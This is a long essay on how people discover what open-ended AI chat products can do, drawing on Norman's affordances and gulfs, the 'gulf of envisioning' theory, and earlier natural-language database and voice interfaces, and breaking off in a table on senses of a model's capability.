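# Discovering what an open-ended AI system can do, and the gulf of envisioning

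## From visible controls to an empty text box

A general-purpose AI model can attempt many kinds of task on request, without a fixed list of functions. Most people use one through a chat product such as ChatGPT, where they type a request, called a prompt, into a text box. The same box takes a question about tax law, a paragraph to translate or a request for a birthday poem. It gives little indication of which tasks are worth trying, and people often cannot tell what the system can do or how to word a request to get the result they want. Human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, has had terms for this kind of difficulty since the 1980s.

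The keys of a pocket calculator show what it can do. A first-time user sees digits, a plus sign and a square-root sign, and can fairly assume that a calculator with no key for currency conversion doesn't convert currencies. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, compare the calculator with ChatGPT along three dimensions. The calculator's makers fixed its functions in advance, while ChatGPT's function depends on the request. ChatGPT also accepts vague requests, whereas the calculator needs its input in an exact form. Finally, the same prompt can produce different text each time, but pressing the same keys on a calculator always gives the same result. One of their examples is a request to rewrite an appliance's installation instructions so that a five-year-old could follow them, a function no designer would have given its own key.

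### Affordances and the signs that reveal them

The psychologist J. J. Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment makes possible for the animal in it. Don Norman, a cognitive scientist, brought the term into design in 1988. In *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, Norman (2013) notes that most chairs afford lifting, but only to people strong enough to lift them, which rules out small children. An affordance is therefore a relationship between a thing and its user, and inspecting the thing alone can't show whether it exists. Similarly, a system that can find the fault in a computer program affords debugging only to someone who has a program and can paste it in.

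Gibson held that an affordance exists whether or not anyone perceives it. Norman had meant only the perceivable ones, as he admitted in *Signifiers, not affordances*, a 2008 column for ACM Interactions. Designers soon stretched the word further, drawing a circle on a touch screen and calling the circle an affordance. Norman objected that the whole screen already responded to touch, and the circle only showed people where to put their fingers. He called such marks signifiers, a term that covers any perceivable sign, deliberate or accidental, of what someone can do with a thing and how.

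Discoverability is how easily users can find out which actions a system makes possible and how to perform them. A device that works perfectly can still lack it entirely. Norman once washed his hands in a London hotel and could not empty the sink. He looked for a control, tried to pry up the stopper with a spoon, and finally went down to the front desk, where the staff told him to push down on the stopper. The stopper had the affordance but no signifier to show that it could be pushed.

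He makes the same point about software with an imagined designer whose app recommends restaurants. Swiping left or right shows another restaurant, swiping up shows the menu, and swiping down shows which friends are there. In the designer's tests, people find the other restaurants but miss the menus and the friends. Adding an arrow and a label at each edge of the screen solves the problem because there are only four things to label.

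A chat box has signifiers too. The cursor and the outline of the box show people where to type, but not what typing will achieve, which is what a newcomer needs to know. Norman also describes accidental signifiers, such as a path worn across a field by earlier walkers, which helps a stranger find the best way across. An empty text box shows no such trace of earlier use, so it looks the same to a new user even if millions of people have already found uses for the system.

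### Seven stages and two gulfs

Finding out what is possible is only one part of using something. Norman (2013), in *The Design of Everyday Things*, which includes the chapter on doors and sinks, divides an action into seven stages: one for the goal, three for carrying it out and three for judging the result. His example is a man reading in an armchair at dusk as the page grows dim. Suppose the lamp beside him has a dead bulb.

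1. **Goal.** He wants more light.
2. **Plan.** He could open the curtains, move to a brighter seat or turn on the lamp. He settles on the lamp.
3. **Specify.** He works out the movements: which hand, which switch.
4. **Perform.** He presses the switch.
5. **Perceive.** He sees that the room is as dim as before.
6. **Interpret.** He takes this to mean that the bulb has gone, or that someone has unplugged the lamp.
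7. **Compare.** He wanted to read and still can't, so he goes back to the plan and gets up to open the curtains.

Norman offers the cycle as a simplification. With practice, people notice most of the stages mainly when something is new or goes wrong. Goals also serve larger goals. The man in the armchair wants light to read a recipe, and he is reading the recipe so he can cook and eat. A lamp can serve only the lowest of these goals. A user of a general-purpose model can ask for help at any level, from a question about one line of the recipe to a plan for the whole dinner, and has to choose which.

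In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) named two of the distances in this cycle. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a user intends and the actions the interface accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the system shows and the user's understanding of whether the goal was met. Norman illustrates both with a landlady's jammed filing cabinet, which he opened by hitting it. The handle made it obvious that one should pull, but once pulling had failed, nothing about the cabinet suggested what else to try (execution). After each twist and shove, nothing showed whether the drawer was any nearer to opening (evaluation).

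Designers narrow the gulf of execution with signifiers, with controls whose layout matches their effects, and with constraints that rule out wrong moves. They narrow the gulf of evaluation with feedback. A sound understanding of how the thing works, which Norman calls a conceptual model, helps with both. Hutchins and colleagues show how much the form of feedback matters. In their example, an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising, but the only meter shows the current level, so the operator has to watch it for a while and subtract one reading from another. Adding a display of the rate of change removes that work without changing the tank.

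Subramonyam and colleagues argue that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because users no longer have to translate what they want into commands and menu choices. The gulf of evaluation may widen, since the output varies and someone has to check it. They also argue that users face another gulf before these two, the gulf of envisioning. This is the distance between a user's initial intention and a prompt written with foresight about how the model could fulfil that intention well.

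Hutchins and colleagues warned in their 1985 paper about systems that try to do everything. An interface built around one kind of task makes that task easy but, in the extreme case, makes everything else impossible, while a fully general one leaves the user to build each task out of tiny steps. The compromise at the time was to add specialised functions to a general system, as programmers had done with the language Lisp and the operating system Unix. The manuals grew until, in the paper's words, "not even system experts know all that is present." Systems therefore had undiscovered functions long before chatbots, but programmers had written every function in Lisp and Unix, and a patient reader with a complete manual could have looked them up.

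### Why a general-purpose model has no manual of this kind

Developers train a general-purpose model rather than writing its functions one at a time. They gather a very large and varied body of text, often with images and computer code, and adjust the numbers inside a network until it predicts well what comes next. To predict many kinds of text well, the network has to learn many kinds of regularities, such as how French sentences correspond to English ones, how a proof proceeds, and what a polite refusal sounds like. A user can later draw on these regularities to get a translation or a proof, although no programmer wrote a routine for either.

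A second round of training then teaches the model to respond to requests, and here developers do aim at particular skills, such as programming. They know a lot about what they have made, but they discover much of it afterwards, by running tests, bringing in outside testers and learning from customers' reports. The calculator's engineer, by contrast, could have listed its functions before the first one left the factory. Each test of a model covers only the tasks that somebody thought to include, and developers cannot currently list its other abilities by reading the network's numbers.

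### The model and the product

People interact with a product that a company builds around a model, not with the model itself. The model turns an input into an output. The software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions is called a harness, and each part of the harness changes what a user can do.

A model on its own has no access to this morning's news, but it can report on it if the product includes a search tool. It can write a program, but it can run the program only if the product provides somewhere to do so. It keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so a product with memory stores notes and adds them to later prompts. System instructions are text that the company places before the user's prompt, and a bank might use them to keep its assistant to the subject of banking. Safeguards stop some requests or answers, and they can be part of either the product or the model,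 because a company can put a filter around the model or train the model itself to refuse.

Two products built on the same model can have quite different affordances, because designers deliberately choose which abilities to offer. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He et al., 2024) advises product teams to decide whether users should have access to abilities beyond the intended use. Where the output appears also matters. *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, Muller et al., 2023) notes that programmers could correct the output of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, on the spot because it ran inside their code editor. Image generators at the time only returned a gallery of pictures, so anyone who wanted to fix a detail had to take the picture to another program.

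The user sees only a text box, not the model, tools and company instructions behind it. When a request fails, the model may lack the ability, the product may lack the tool, the company's instructions may forbid the task, or a different wording might have worked. These cases can look alike to the user.

### Two guidelines that suited narrower systems

Designers of AI products had explicit advice on explaining what a system can do before chatbots became common. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a project based at Microsoft, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) condensed 168 recommendations from industry and academic sources into 18 guidelines. The first two apply when a user first encounters a system. Guideline 1 is "Make clear what the system can do." The paper's example is an activity tracker that displays every quantity it measures (steps, distance and calories) and explains how it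 measures them. Guideline 2 is "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do," which means helping people understand how often it may make mistakes. The example is a music service that introduces its suggestions with "we think you'll like."

The team then asked 49 design practitioners to look for cases where 20 popular products followed or broke the guidelines. The team found that products widely followed Guideline 1, while Guideline 2 was relevant but not widely followed. Some participants had confused the two, so the team reworded both to clarify the difference between what a system does and how well it does it.

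The good result for guideline 1 may partly reflect the test, in which each practitioner examined a single feature of a product, such as route planning, step counting or album suggestions. A designer can describe a feature like that in a line or two. The voice assistants came closest to an open-ended system, but practitioners tested them only on setting a reminder. One practitioner complained that the assistant offered no hints about what it could do beyond the requested task.

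With a general-purpose model that complaint becomes hard to answer. In the 2024 paper, Weisz and colleagues say that guideline 1 "may be difficult to implement" for generative systems, because the underlying models behave in ways nobody anticipated and because users work towards a result by trial and error. They did not test this judgement about design, but it follows easily from the way developers make these models. Designers cannot list everything a model can do because nobody knows all of it. A dozen sample tasks on the opening screen would leave out nearly everything, while an invitation to ask anything would promise too much and give newcomers no idea where to begin. What users learn from experience also goes out of date when the company changes the model or its tools, which is a reason to take seriously another of the 18 guidelines, on notifying users when a system gains or changes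 abilities.

Guideline 2 is arguably harder still. A step counter has roughly one error rate, which anyone can estimate by walking a hundred steps and looking at the display. A general-purpose model has a different error rate for every kind of task, including kinds that nobody has measured. Repeating a request does not establish how reliable the model is either, since, as Weisz and colleagues stressed in 2023, the same input can produce several outputs of uneven quality. Their examples of failure are a requested picture of a bunny with a carrot that contains no carrot, and a requested ten-word sentence that runs well past ten words. A standing notice that the system can make mistakes is accurate, but it does not help users decide which answers to check because it applies equally to all of them. Weisz and colleagues suggest marking the parts of an output that need human review, perhaps with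 the model's own confidence scores, but caution that in some cases those scores may not reflect the quality of the output.

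## The gulf of envisioning and its three gaps

The man in Norman's armchair example decides to turn on the lamp almost without thinking. Research on interfaces has mostly taken this step, from a goal to a definite intention, for granted. Designers of a word processor, for example, make sure that cut and paste work without asking why a writer wants to move a paragraph. Subramonyam and colleagues, who wrote a first version of their theory in 2023 and published a revised one in 2024, argue that this step becomes the hard part with language models.

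The paper's calculator comparison has three dimensions: functional flexibility, intent specificity and output determinacy. Users of a chat product have to do planning that designers used to do for them.

### "Intentions are the actions"

In this theory, a goal, such as writing a Wikipedia article about chocolate, is broader than an intention, such as including a section on ethical cacao farming. People arrive at intentions by thinking through the task. Even someone setting an alarm first has to work out, without using the clock, when to leave for work and how long it takes to get ready.

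With ordinary software, people combine this thinking with a rough idea of how the program behaves. In one of the paper's examples, a writer plans a long heading about the ethics of cacao farming in various tropical regions, pictures it on the page, and shortens it because it would look cumbersome. The writer can do this because typing a heading has a predictable effect. Users can't rehearse this way with a chat box, because even experts can't reliably predict what a given wording will produce. A chat box also has no heading button, so users can only describe what they want, which is what the paper means by "intentions are the actions."

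They describe three routes from a goal to a result. The shortest is to state only the goal ("Write me a Wikipedia article about Chocolate"). This is often a sensible use of effort, and the result may be good enough because the model's training data included Wikipedia.

A longer route is to imagine doing the task oneself, work out the intentions along the way, and put them into the prompt. The paper calls this envisioning, and predicts that it will give better results because the model learned from texts by people who had done similar planning. It is also tiring, because writers normally alternate between planning and writing, whereas a detailed prompt requires the planning without the writing. The paper compares this to giving someone instructions for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one.

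The user's remaining option is to move the model's draft into a tool built for the task, such as a word processor, and continue working there. The user can then go back to alternating between planning and writing.

### A retirement toast

Suppose a nurse has to give a toast at the retirement party of the ward manager she has worked under for twelve years. She wants the room to laugh and her boss to feel appreciated. She asks a chatbot for a retirement toast for her boss.

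She already faces the **capability gap**, because she has to decide what task to set. She has asked for a finished toast, but she could have asked the model to interview her for stories, suggest ten opening lines, cut her own draft to two minutes, or check whether a joke about the hospital director might offend. These options don't occur to her, partly because she has never divided the job into parts and partly because she doesn't know a chat product can do them.

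Suppose she then thinks of three stories and decides to have the model turn them into a short speech. She now faces the **instruction gap**, the problem of how to tell the model what she wants. She asks for something funny but not too funny and gets puns. Her own humour is dry, so she tries "dry" and then "understated." The text changes each time, but it would also change somewhat if she sent the same prompt twice, so she can't tell what effect her wording had. Pasting in one of her old emails might convey the tone better than any adjective, but she may not think of it.

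The **intentionality gap** concerns what to expect of the output, and it is widest if she stops after her first request. The model has returned a fluent one-minute speech about dedication and well-earned rest. She has little to judge it against because she hasn't decided whether to mention the manager's late husband, or whether the speech is for the ward or for the directors in the front row. The authors say that people in this position struggle to tell whether the model could do better, and how. They may simply accept what they get.

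### The same labels on different difficulties

The gaps can be defined differently from how they were in the toast example. The 2023 version first defines the capability gap as not knowing "whether LLMs can accomplish the task" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chat product). It later defines the same gap as failing to work out how to carry out an intention. Its example is a request to cut a two-page text to one page, which doesn't specify what to keep. According to the paper, the language gap, later renamed the instruction gap, also explains the root causes of the capability gap, so the two overlap.

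A year after the revised paper, Subramonyam and Seifert's conference abstract *Envisioning* (2025) swapped the labels of the first and third gaps. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026), which describes a 45-minute lesson built on the theory, changed the definitions again to suit beginner programmers.

| Where | Capability gap | Instruction gap | Intentionality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
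| Subramonyam and colleagues, 2023, introduction | Whether the model can do the task | How to instruct the model | How to evaluate the output |
| The same paper, body | How to carry out an intention | How to express an intention in words | What the output should be about |
| The same authors, 2024, conclusion | Which intentions the model can perform | How to say what is needed | What to expect and how to evaluate it |
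| Subramonyam and Seifert, 2025 | What to expect in the output | How to give instructions | What the task should be |
| *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, 2026 | Describing the problem | Phrasing the prompt | Assessing the output |

From here on, the capability gap means not knowing what task to set, given what the model can do. The instruction gap means not knowing how to instruct the model, and the intentionality gap means not knowing what to expect of the output. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) summarises the theory as the same three questions. This reading also keeps the gaps distinct, whereas the "how to carry it out" version of the capability gap overlaps with the instruction gap. Adopting the 2025 labels would reverse the terms of the 2024 paper, which later authors have mostly built on, although "intentionality" is a natural word for deciding what one wants.

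A drawback of the chosen reading is that "what task to set" covers two kinds of ignorance, about the user's own work and about the machine, and a person can have either without the other.

### Is it a separate gulf?

When Norman stood at the hotel sink, he knew exactly what he wanted but not how to get it, a clear case of the gulf of execution. *Texterial* (2026), on tools for writing with language models, places most of the new difficulties under the older gulfs of execution and evaluation. Uncertainty about what a model can do and the looseness of language as an input fall under execution, and uncertainty about what to expect falls under evaluation. The theory's 2023 version calls the gulf of execution "immediately evident" in text-based interaction with a model, while its 2025 abstract says the gulf of envisioning replaces it.

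One way to separate the two is to replace the model with a good human ghostwriter. The nurse would have little trouble getting her instructions across, because the ghostwriter would understand almost any phrasing and ask about the rest, so the gulf of execution would nearly close. But she would still have to decide whether to mention the late husband. By this test, the instruction gap is mostly the gulf of execution in a new setting, and the theory's own contribution is its account of how people decide what to ask for.

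The paper separates the intentionality gap from the gulf of evaluation more explicitly. A better display narrows a gulf of evaluation, as it did for the operator of the water tank. It would not help the nurse, who can already see every word of her toast but lacks a standard to judge it by. The paper overstates the contrast when it says that success in traditional computer tasks is binary. Someone designing a poster in a drawing program doesn't get a plain yes or no either, but does make a long series of small choices and has a sense of the purpose of each.

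Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues (2023), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, examine similar difficulties in terms of metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. They compare the user to a manager who has to know what she wants, divide it into tasks she can delegate, judge the results, and decide whether to delegate at all. People writing to a senior colleague get the tone right without having to describe it, but they may have to describe it to a model. In one study cited in the paper, writers found giving explicit instructions much harder than giving the system text to work on, because instructing it distracted them from their own argument. When a result disappoints, the user also has to guess whether the cause was a vague prompt, a wrong setting, a weak model or bad luck.

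At the moment of prompting, the two accounts describe nearly the same thing. However, metacognition is an ability of the person. Teachers can train it, and psychologists can measure it, for instance by asking people how confident they are before a task and comparing the answers with their results. A gulf depends on the person, the task and the system together, and nobody has an agreed way to measure its width. Metacognitive demands also extend further, to whether someone should use a model for a job at all and how far to trust their own checking. In a chess study that Tankelevitch and colleagues cite, only players' confidence in themselves predicted how much they relied on an AI's advice. Their confidence in the AI did not. (The AI in that study was not a generative one.)

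*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) introduces specification alignment, the process by which user and system come to agree on the outcome the user wants. Its example is the request "Write a TODO app," which leaves open the programming language, the device and the features. A coding assistant could reply with a fuller description, such as an app in JavaScript and HTML that lets people add and delete items, and the user could correct it before the work begins. The paper treats agreement on how the system should do the work, and help with checking the result, as separate matters.

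A user and a system can agree on a plan that turns out to be bad. The nurse might confirm every detail of the model's plan and regret the toast as soon as she reads it aloud. *How Systems Treat Intent* similarly describes the gulf of envisioning as the user's difficulty in forming an intention, not what a system does with the intention it receives. The gulf overlaps with specification alignment at the capability gap, because Terry and colleagues count teaching users what the system can do as part of that alignment. They doubt that a very general system could ever teach this completely.

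### Two users who fit badly

An archivist has photographs of two hundred pages from a baptism register in nineteenth-century German handwriting, and she wants a spreadsheet of the names and dates. She can state the request in one sentence and check any row against the photograph, so she has little or no instruction gap or intentionality gap. But she has a capability gap, because she believes that no chatbot can read old handwriting and so never asks one to try.

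The description in the 2023 introduction fits her exactly. The "how to carry it out" definition does not cover her case, and neither would "what task to set" without the words "given what the model can do." Her case shows that the capability gap can exist alone. Little of her trouble is a failure of imagination, since she only doubts the machine, and she could test that doubt in a minute with one page. She would learn a good deal from a success but less from a failure, because a clearer photograph or a different product might have worked.

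The opposite case is someone who opens a chat product because everyone at work talks about it, but has nothing in mind to ask. The gulf of envisioning is the distance from an initial intention to a prompt, so the concept doesn't apply to someone without an intention. Data visualisation researchers met this problem earlier. People exploring a dataset often lack a question, and *A Multiliteracy Model for Interactive Visualization Literacy* (2026) recounts that Lam proposed a "gulf of goal formation" alongside the gulfs of execution and evaluation. Tools built to narrow the gulf of envisioning can still leave users without a goal. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested a spreadsheet assistant that helps people formulate their requests, and acknowledges that these aids assume users already know their goals. It also found that the difficulty of envisioning continues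 after the work has started.

Tankelevitch and colleagues are less worried about users without a goal, because someone who is only playing may not need a careful prompt, and goals can form during use. That seems right for play, but it is less helpful for a tenant in a deposit dispute who never thinks to ask a model about it.

Subramonyam and colleagues touch on this problem when they discuss the limits of their model. They cite a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of a brick. People tend to fixate on its weight and suggest an anchor or a paperweight, and fewer think of grinding it up to colour crayons. People also differ in how readily they get from a goal to intentions, and the model does not explain why. It works best for users like the nurse, who have a rough aim and need to make it specific.

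### What the theory rests on

The authors based the three gaps on existing work in cognitive science, including a well-known model of how writers plan, write and review, and on other researchers' reports of people struggling with prompts. No controlled test supports the gaps. The authors then used them to examine three products: ChatGPT, Spellburst (a research tool with which artists make images through code) and Cursor (a code editor). They noted, for instance, that ChatGPT's sample prompts gave some idea of what it could do but were too general to help anyone plan, and that it kept no history of regenerated answers that would let users compare wordings. They drew their design advice from a looser survey of 12 systems.

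These analyses show that the categories are usable, but they can't show that users have three distinct difficulties, because they started with three categories and sorted the features into them. Subramonyam and Seifert say their model draws on protocols (records of people working with generative AI), but their abstract doesn't give the number of people or any results.

The paper proposes comparing prompts that make the intention evident with prompts that don't. The intentionality gap suggests another test. If the gap is real, people who plan a toast before seeing a draft should be better at judging the draft than people who only state the goal, even when both groups read the same text.

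Parts of the argument are also dated. In 2023 the authors wrote that language models don't remember past interactions and that small changes of wording can alter the output significantly. Products now keep notes from one conversation to the next, and it would take experiments to find out how much wording still matters. These changes mostly affect the instruction gap. They don't affect the claim that people have to decide what they want.

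### If prompting is a passing fad

Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and one of Terry's co-authors, goes further. She argues in *Prompting Considered Harmful*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, that prompting began as a way for engineers to test and debug models and became the standard interface for everyone else. She wants the industry to phase it out and expects people to look back on it as "a fad of the early 2020s."

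She mainly argues that prompting only looks like natural language. People in conversation read each other's cues and ask when something is unclear. Successful prompts, especially for images, can be strings of style words and numerical settings that nobody would say aloud, and people buy them in marketplaces. She adds that the problem extends to research when scientists try dozens of prompts and report only the one that worked. She suggests replacing prompting with true natural-language conversation, gestures, direct editing on screen, menus and templates, systems that infer what people want from context, and even interfaces that read brain signals.

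If Morris is right, a theory about writing prompts might apply for only a few unusual years. The best reply draws on the alarm clock example. Subramonyam and colleagues hold that forming intentions is part of the task and independent of the system. Even an interface that read the nurse's thoughts perfectly would find no decision about the late husband until she had made one. Morris's article is compatible with this, since she says that the purpose of any AI interface is to let users express their intent, and they must have an intent before they can express it. She also grants that free conversation does not help newcomers understand what a system can do, so a better input method would not by itself close the capability gap either. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) cites Morris and the gulf of envisioning together as reasons to give users more structure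 than a chat.

One weakness in the reply is that the 2023 version elsewhere connects intention formation to the interface, which is in tension with calling it independent of the system. Both can be partly true. The nurse has to decide what to say whatever tool she uses, but a tool can make the deciding easier. A system that knew her calendar and her old emails might offer three different toasts, and picking one is less work than inventing one. Even with three good drafts, she would need some idea of what the evening was for, though she might get that idea from reading them. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, still call prompting the de facto way of using these models, and they think that narrowing the gulf will take both better interfaces and models that understand their users better.

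## Earlier language interfaces with hidden but fixed functions

Computers that take requests in plain English are much older than chatbots. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) dates the first prototypes of such database interfaces to the late 1960s and early 1970s. The best known, LUNAR, answered typed questions about chemical analyses of moon rocks. Apple launched Siri, which takes spoken requests, in 2011. As with Lisp and Unix, programmers had written every function of these systems, but users could not see a list of them. They show how people cope when a system's functions are fixed but hidden.

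### Staying within the language

In the 1960s, a computer grammar for the whole of English was not yet feasible, so researchers wrote "microgrammars" that covered part of it. *A Prerequisite to the Utility of Microgrammars* (Watt, 1965) compares the user of such a system to an American archaeologist who meets a French colleague who speaks a little English. The American tries a simple sentence about archaeology. If the Frenchman understands it, the American tries a similar one, and gradually works out how much English they share. But he will keep going beyond what the Frenchman understands, because he assumes that a sentence similar to one that worked will work too.

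If a computer accepts the question "Is a neuron here?", the user may then try "Is there a neuron here?" or "Can you find any neurons here?", which mean much the same but have a different structure. Or the user may keep the structure and ask about an astrocyte (another kind of brain cell) or, in Watt's most far-fetched example, a zeppelin.

Watt argued that people would find it harder to stay within a permitted portion of English than within ALGOL, a programming language of the time. Programmers usually notice when they make up a new expression in ALGOL, but an English speaker can leave the permitted portion with an ordinary sentence. He knew of no experiment that had tested this, but thought one would be easy to devise.

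In a later article, *Habitability* (1968), Watt called a language habitable if its users can express themselves without using sentences it does not allow. A habitable language can be smaller than English if it serves a single subject. However, Watt thought that the set of all suitable sentences would be impossibly large for any subject of interest, so designers would have to reduce it while keeping the language habitable. In 1965 he had proposed finding the disallowed sentences that people use most often and adding them to the grammar. He conceded that this work would never end if each addition led users to try just as many new disallowed sentences.

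Watt was mainly concerned with sentence structure and thought it far easier to add words to a grammar. But the number of different words people use was also a problem. In *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication*, Furnas and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for things in five areas related to computer applications. In every area, two people favoured the same word less than 20% of the time. In an earlier paper, quoted by the blogger Durusau, the same researchers put agreement between random pairs of people at 10 to 20%. The subjects in that paper included recipes for main courses.

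Suppose a designer files a recipe under the single word "stew." If designers choose names the way other people do, at least four in five newcomers will first try another word, such as "casserole" or "beef." That search will fail even if they are sure the recipe is there. The designer can add synonyms, each of which helps a few more people, or display the names so that people only have to recognise the right one.

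### Two ways for a question to fail

A plain-language database interface can reject a question because it falls outside either the system's linguistic coverage (the range of wordings it can analyse) or its conceptual coverage (the range of things it has information about). A system called MASQUE could answer "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" but failed if the user left out the second "bordering," because its linguistic coverage was too narrow. A system with no data on salaries has a gap in its conceptual coverage, so it can't answer a question about them however the user words it.

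Suppose a manager types "What does Thompson earn?" and the system replies that it can't understand the question. If the database contains no salaries, she should stop. If it contains salaries but the system lacks the word "earn," she should rephrase. She tries "What is Thompson's salary?" and gets the same reply. A third wording might still work, but unless one does, she can't tell whether she has asked for something the system can't do (a capability gap) or worded a feasible request badly (an instruction gap).

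Androutsopoulos and colleagues report that some users kept rephrasing questions about things the system had no data on, while others gave up on questions it could have answered if they were worded differently. Successes could also mislead users, since someone who got an answer to the first Baltic question would reasonably assume that MASQUE could handle "and" in general.

*Menu-Based Natural Language Understanding* (Tennant, Ross and colleagues, 1983) describes an evaluation of another database interface, PLANES. The evaluators gave users problems that matched fairly straightforward questions PLANES could answer. But when PLANES rejected some of their sentences, users inferred that it would reject many others. They formed such a limited idea of what it could handle that, even after some practice with the system, they failed to solve many of the problems.

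Some systems gave a reason for each rejection, such as an unknown word, an unknown concept or syntax that was too complex. These reasons help only up to a point, because a program that lacks the word "earn" can report the missing word but can't determine whether the user means something in its database.

Plain-language interfaces did not always do worse than the alternatives. In one experiment that Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe, 55 people, from novices to programmers, queried a database using the query language SQL, a graphical interface and a plain-language interface. None of the three was best overall. Plain language seemed to have an advantage when a question combined data from many tables or was unlike the questions in the training. However, the experimenters had trained the participants and told them what to look up, so the experiment largely did not test how well people could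 find out what they can ask.

### Menus of valid continuations

Tennant and colleagues at Texas Instruments built NLMenu, in which users put sentences together from menus and can't type freely. They had rejected two obvious remedies. Widening a system's coverage until it accepted practically everything was far beyond the technology of 1983. Training users would exclude newcomers, and occasional users would forget what they had learned.

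Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe how a user builds a query to a database of parts and suppliers. The user picks "Find" from a menu of commands, which activates further menus, and then picks "color," "and," "name," "of" and "parts." The menu of modifiers now lists only phrases that can describe a part. The user picks "whose color is" and then picks red from a list of colours that appears. The finished request is "Find color and name of parts whose color is red."

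After each choice, the program checks the unfinished sentence against its grammar and activates only the words or phrases that could come next. Users therefore can't enter a sentence that the system can't process, and Tennant and colleagues claimed a failure rate of 0%. The manager can now also tell from the menus whether the interface covers salaries. If she finds no phrase about them, it doesn't, either because the database lacks them or because whoever built the interface left them out.

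In pilot studies similar to the PLANES evaluation, both experienced computer users and beginners solved all of their problems. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, so this is weak evidence of how well NLMenu would work in general. The paper reports that when users weren't sure which item would lead to the question they wanted, they looked at the inactive menus for hints. They could also easily correct a wrong choice by rubbing it out and picking again.

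In return, users gave up their own wording. NLMenu needed only one phrasing for each question, which kept its grammar small, and participants said they didn't mind. But long questions were tedious to build because users had to search the menus for every phrase. The failure rate doesn't count questions that users wanted to ask but couldn't build.

The menus also had to stay short enough to read. Tennant and colleagues argued that the grammar would keep them short. If an interface has a hundred modifiers and five classes of noun, only about twenty modifiers are likely to make sense for any one noun. They had built interfaces to about ten databases without the menus becoming unmanageable. Their argument assumes that someone can write out the whole grammar, which is feasible for a parts database but not for an open-ended set of abilities.

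### Voice assistants

A speech-only interface cannot display a menu. *How do users know what to say?*, an article on designing such interfaces, compares them to the command line, which also hides a program's functions and limits from users.

For *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 people who had regularly used Siri, Google Now or Cortana for at least a month. Half of them said they did not know what their assistant could do. This left people either overwhelmed or convinced that the assistant could do very little. A user of Google Now, which had far fewer functions than a current chatbot, said, "The things it can do are so broad that I just feel lost."

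All but one of the 14 users had started by playing, for example by looking for jokes programmers had hidden in the system. Playing taught them some of what the assistant could do, but it also led them to expect more than it could deliver on practical requests. Most people made up their minds about an assistant after it had failed at an important task two to six times, and they often went back to simple jobs such as setting reminders. One man gave up on booking cinema tickets through Siri after several attempts, and then used it only for tasks he expected it to do reasonably reliably.

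Two users took their assistants more seriously and put in more work. One read about Siri online and told it who his parents were, so he could ask for a reminder to call his mother when he reached his father's house. People who considered themselves less technical tended to expect more at first and to blame themselves when a request failed. Self-blame doesn't help if the assistant lacks the function, because speaking more carefully won't make the request work.

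The interviews can't show how common these experiences were. The group was small and mostly British, and it included only people who still considered themselves regular users, which left out anyone who had given up on voice assistants.

In *What Can I Say?*, Kirschthaler, Porcheron and Fischer (2020) ran a controlled comparison of two ways for a voice interface to reveal its commands. Both led to significantly better task performance and higher usability ratings than a baseline version. The two strategies differed significantly only in the number of conversational turns per task, according to *Supporting discoverability in voice interfaces* (2020), an account of the same study. The "What Can I Say?" strategy took more turns, but most participants preferred it for frequent use.

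The study covered only first use. Average performance seemed to improve as participants went on, though the researchers did not test this statistically, and they expect people to need less help over time. That makes sense for a fixed set of commands, which a regular user can eventually learn. It is less clear for a product whose abilities keep changing and extend well beyond what a user has tried.

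### What large models change

Large language models remove much of the trouble that Watt and Furnas described. They are trained on text in which people call the same thing by many names, so a request for a stew, a casserole or "that beef thing with carrots" can produce much the same recipe. Leaving out MASQUE's second "bordering" would make little difference. Chat products can also usually handle follow-up questions such as "what about tomorrow." One of Luger and Sellen's interviewees complained that when he asked Siri this after asking about today's weather, it offered to search the web for the phrase. Chat products come close to being habitable in Watt's sense, although wording can still affect the quality of the result.

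It has become harder to know what one can ask a system. The manager who wanted Thompson's salary could, in principle, have asked for a list of the database's tables, but no equivalent list exists for a general-purpose model. People also tend to overestimate a system that handles English well. Androutsopoulos and colleagues noted that users who saw a database interface process ordinary sentences assumed it had common sense and could deduce facts, but most such interfaces had neither ability. Users of large models have better grounds for that assumption, but they still can't tell from a model's fluency whether the product can access payroll data.

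Failures can also be harder to notice with a language model. The older systems mostly rejected what they couldn't handle, and when they misread a question, the result could be obviously wrong. One system, when asked for "titles of employees in los angeles," took "in" for the postal code of Indiana and listed the state where each employee worked. A language model without staff records might produce a believable job title for Thompson. If a chat product does refuse, there are also more possible causes than the two the manager had to consider.

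Some designers of language interfaces still limit the questions users can ask. *Never the Number* (2026) describes GROUNDER, a database interface that uses a language model but answers only questions that fit a set of templates. The model plays no part in the steps that determine whether an answer is correct. The paper credits the idea to earlier database interfaces, whose designers had found that systems covering a wide range of language were hard to make correct. GROUNDER's designers accepted a narrower range because people treat its answers as fact.

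## What counts as a capability, and why some stay hidden

Suppose a colleague tells the archivist that a certain model can read the old handwriting in the baptism register after all. The colleague might mean any of five things.

| Sense of "can" | What it would mean for the register |
|---|---|
| On an ordinary request | She uploads a page, asks for the names and dates, and gets them |
| On some prompt | Some wording gets them, whether or not she would think of it |
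| With a given harness | The model gets them in a product that lets it, for example, enlarge parts of a photograph |
| After light further training | The model gets them once a developer has trained it on a few transcribed pages |
| When permitted | The model gets them for users whom the company allows to use this ability |

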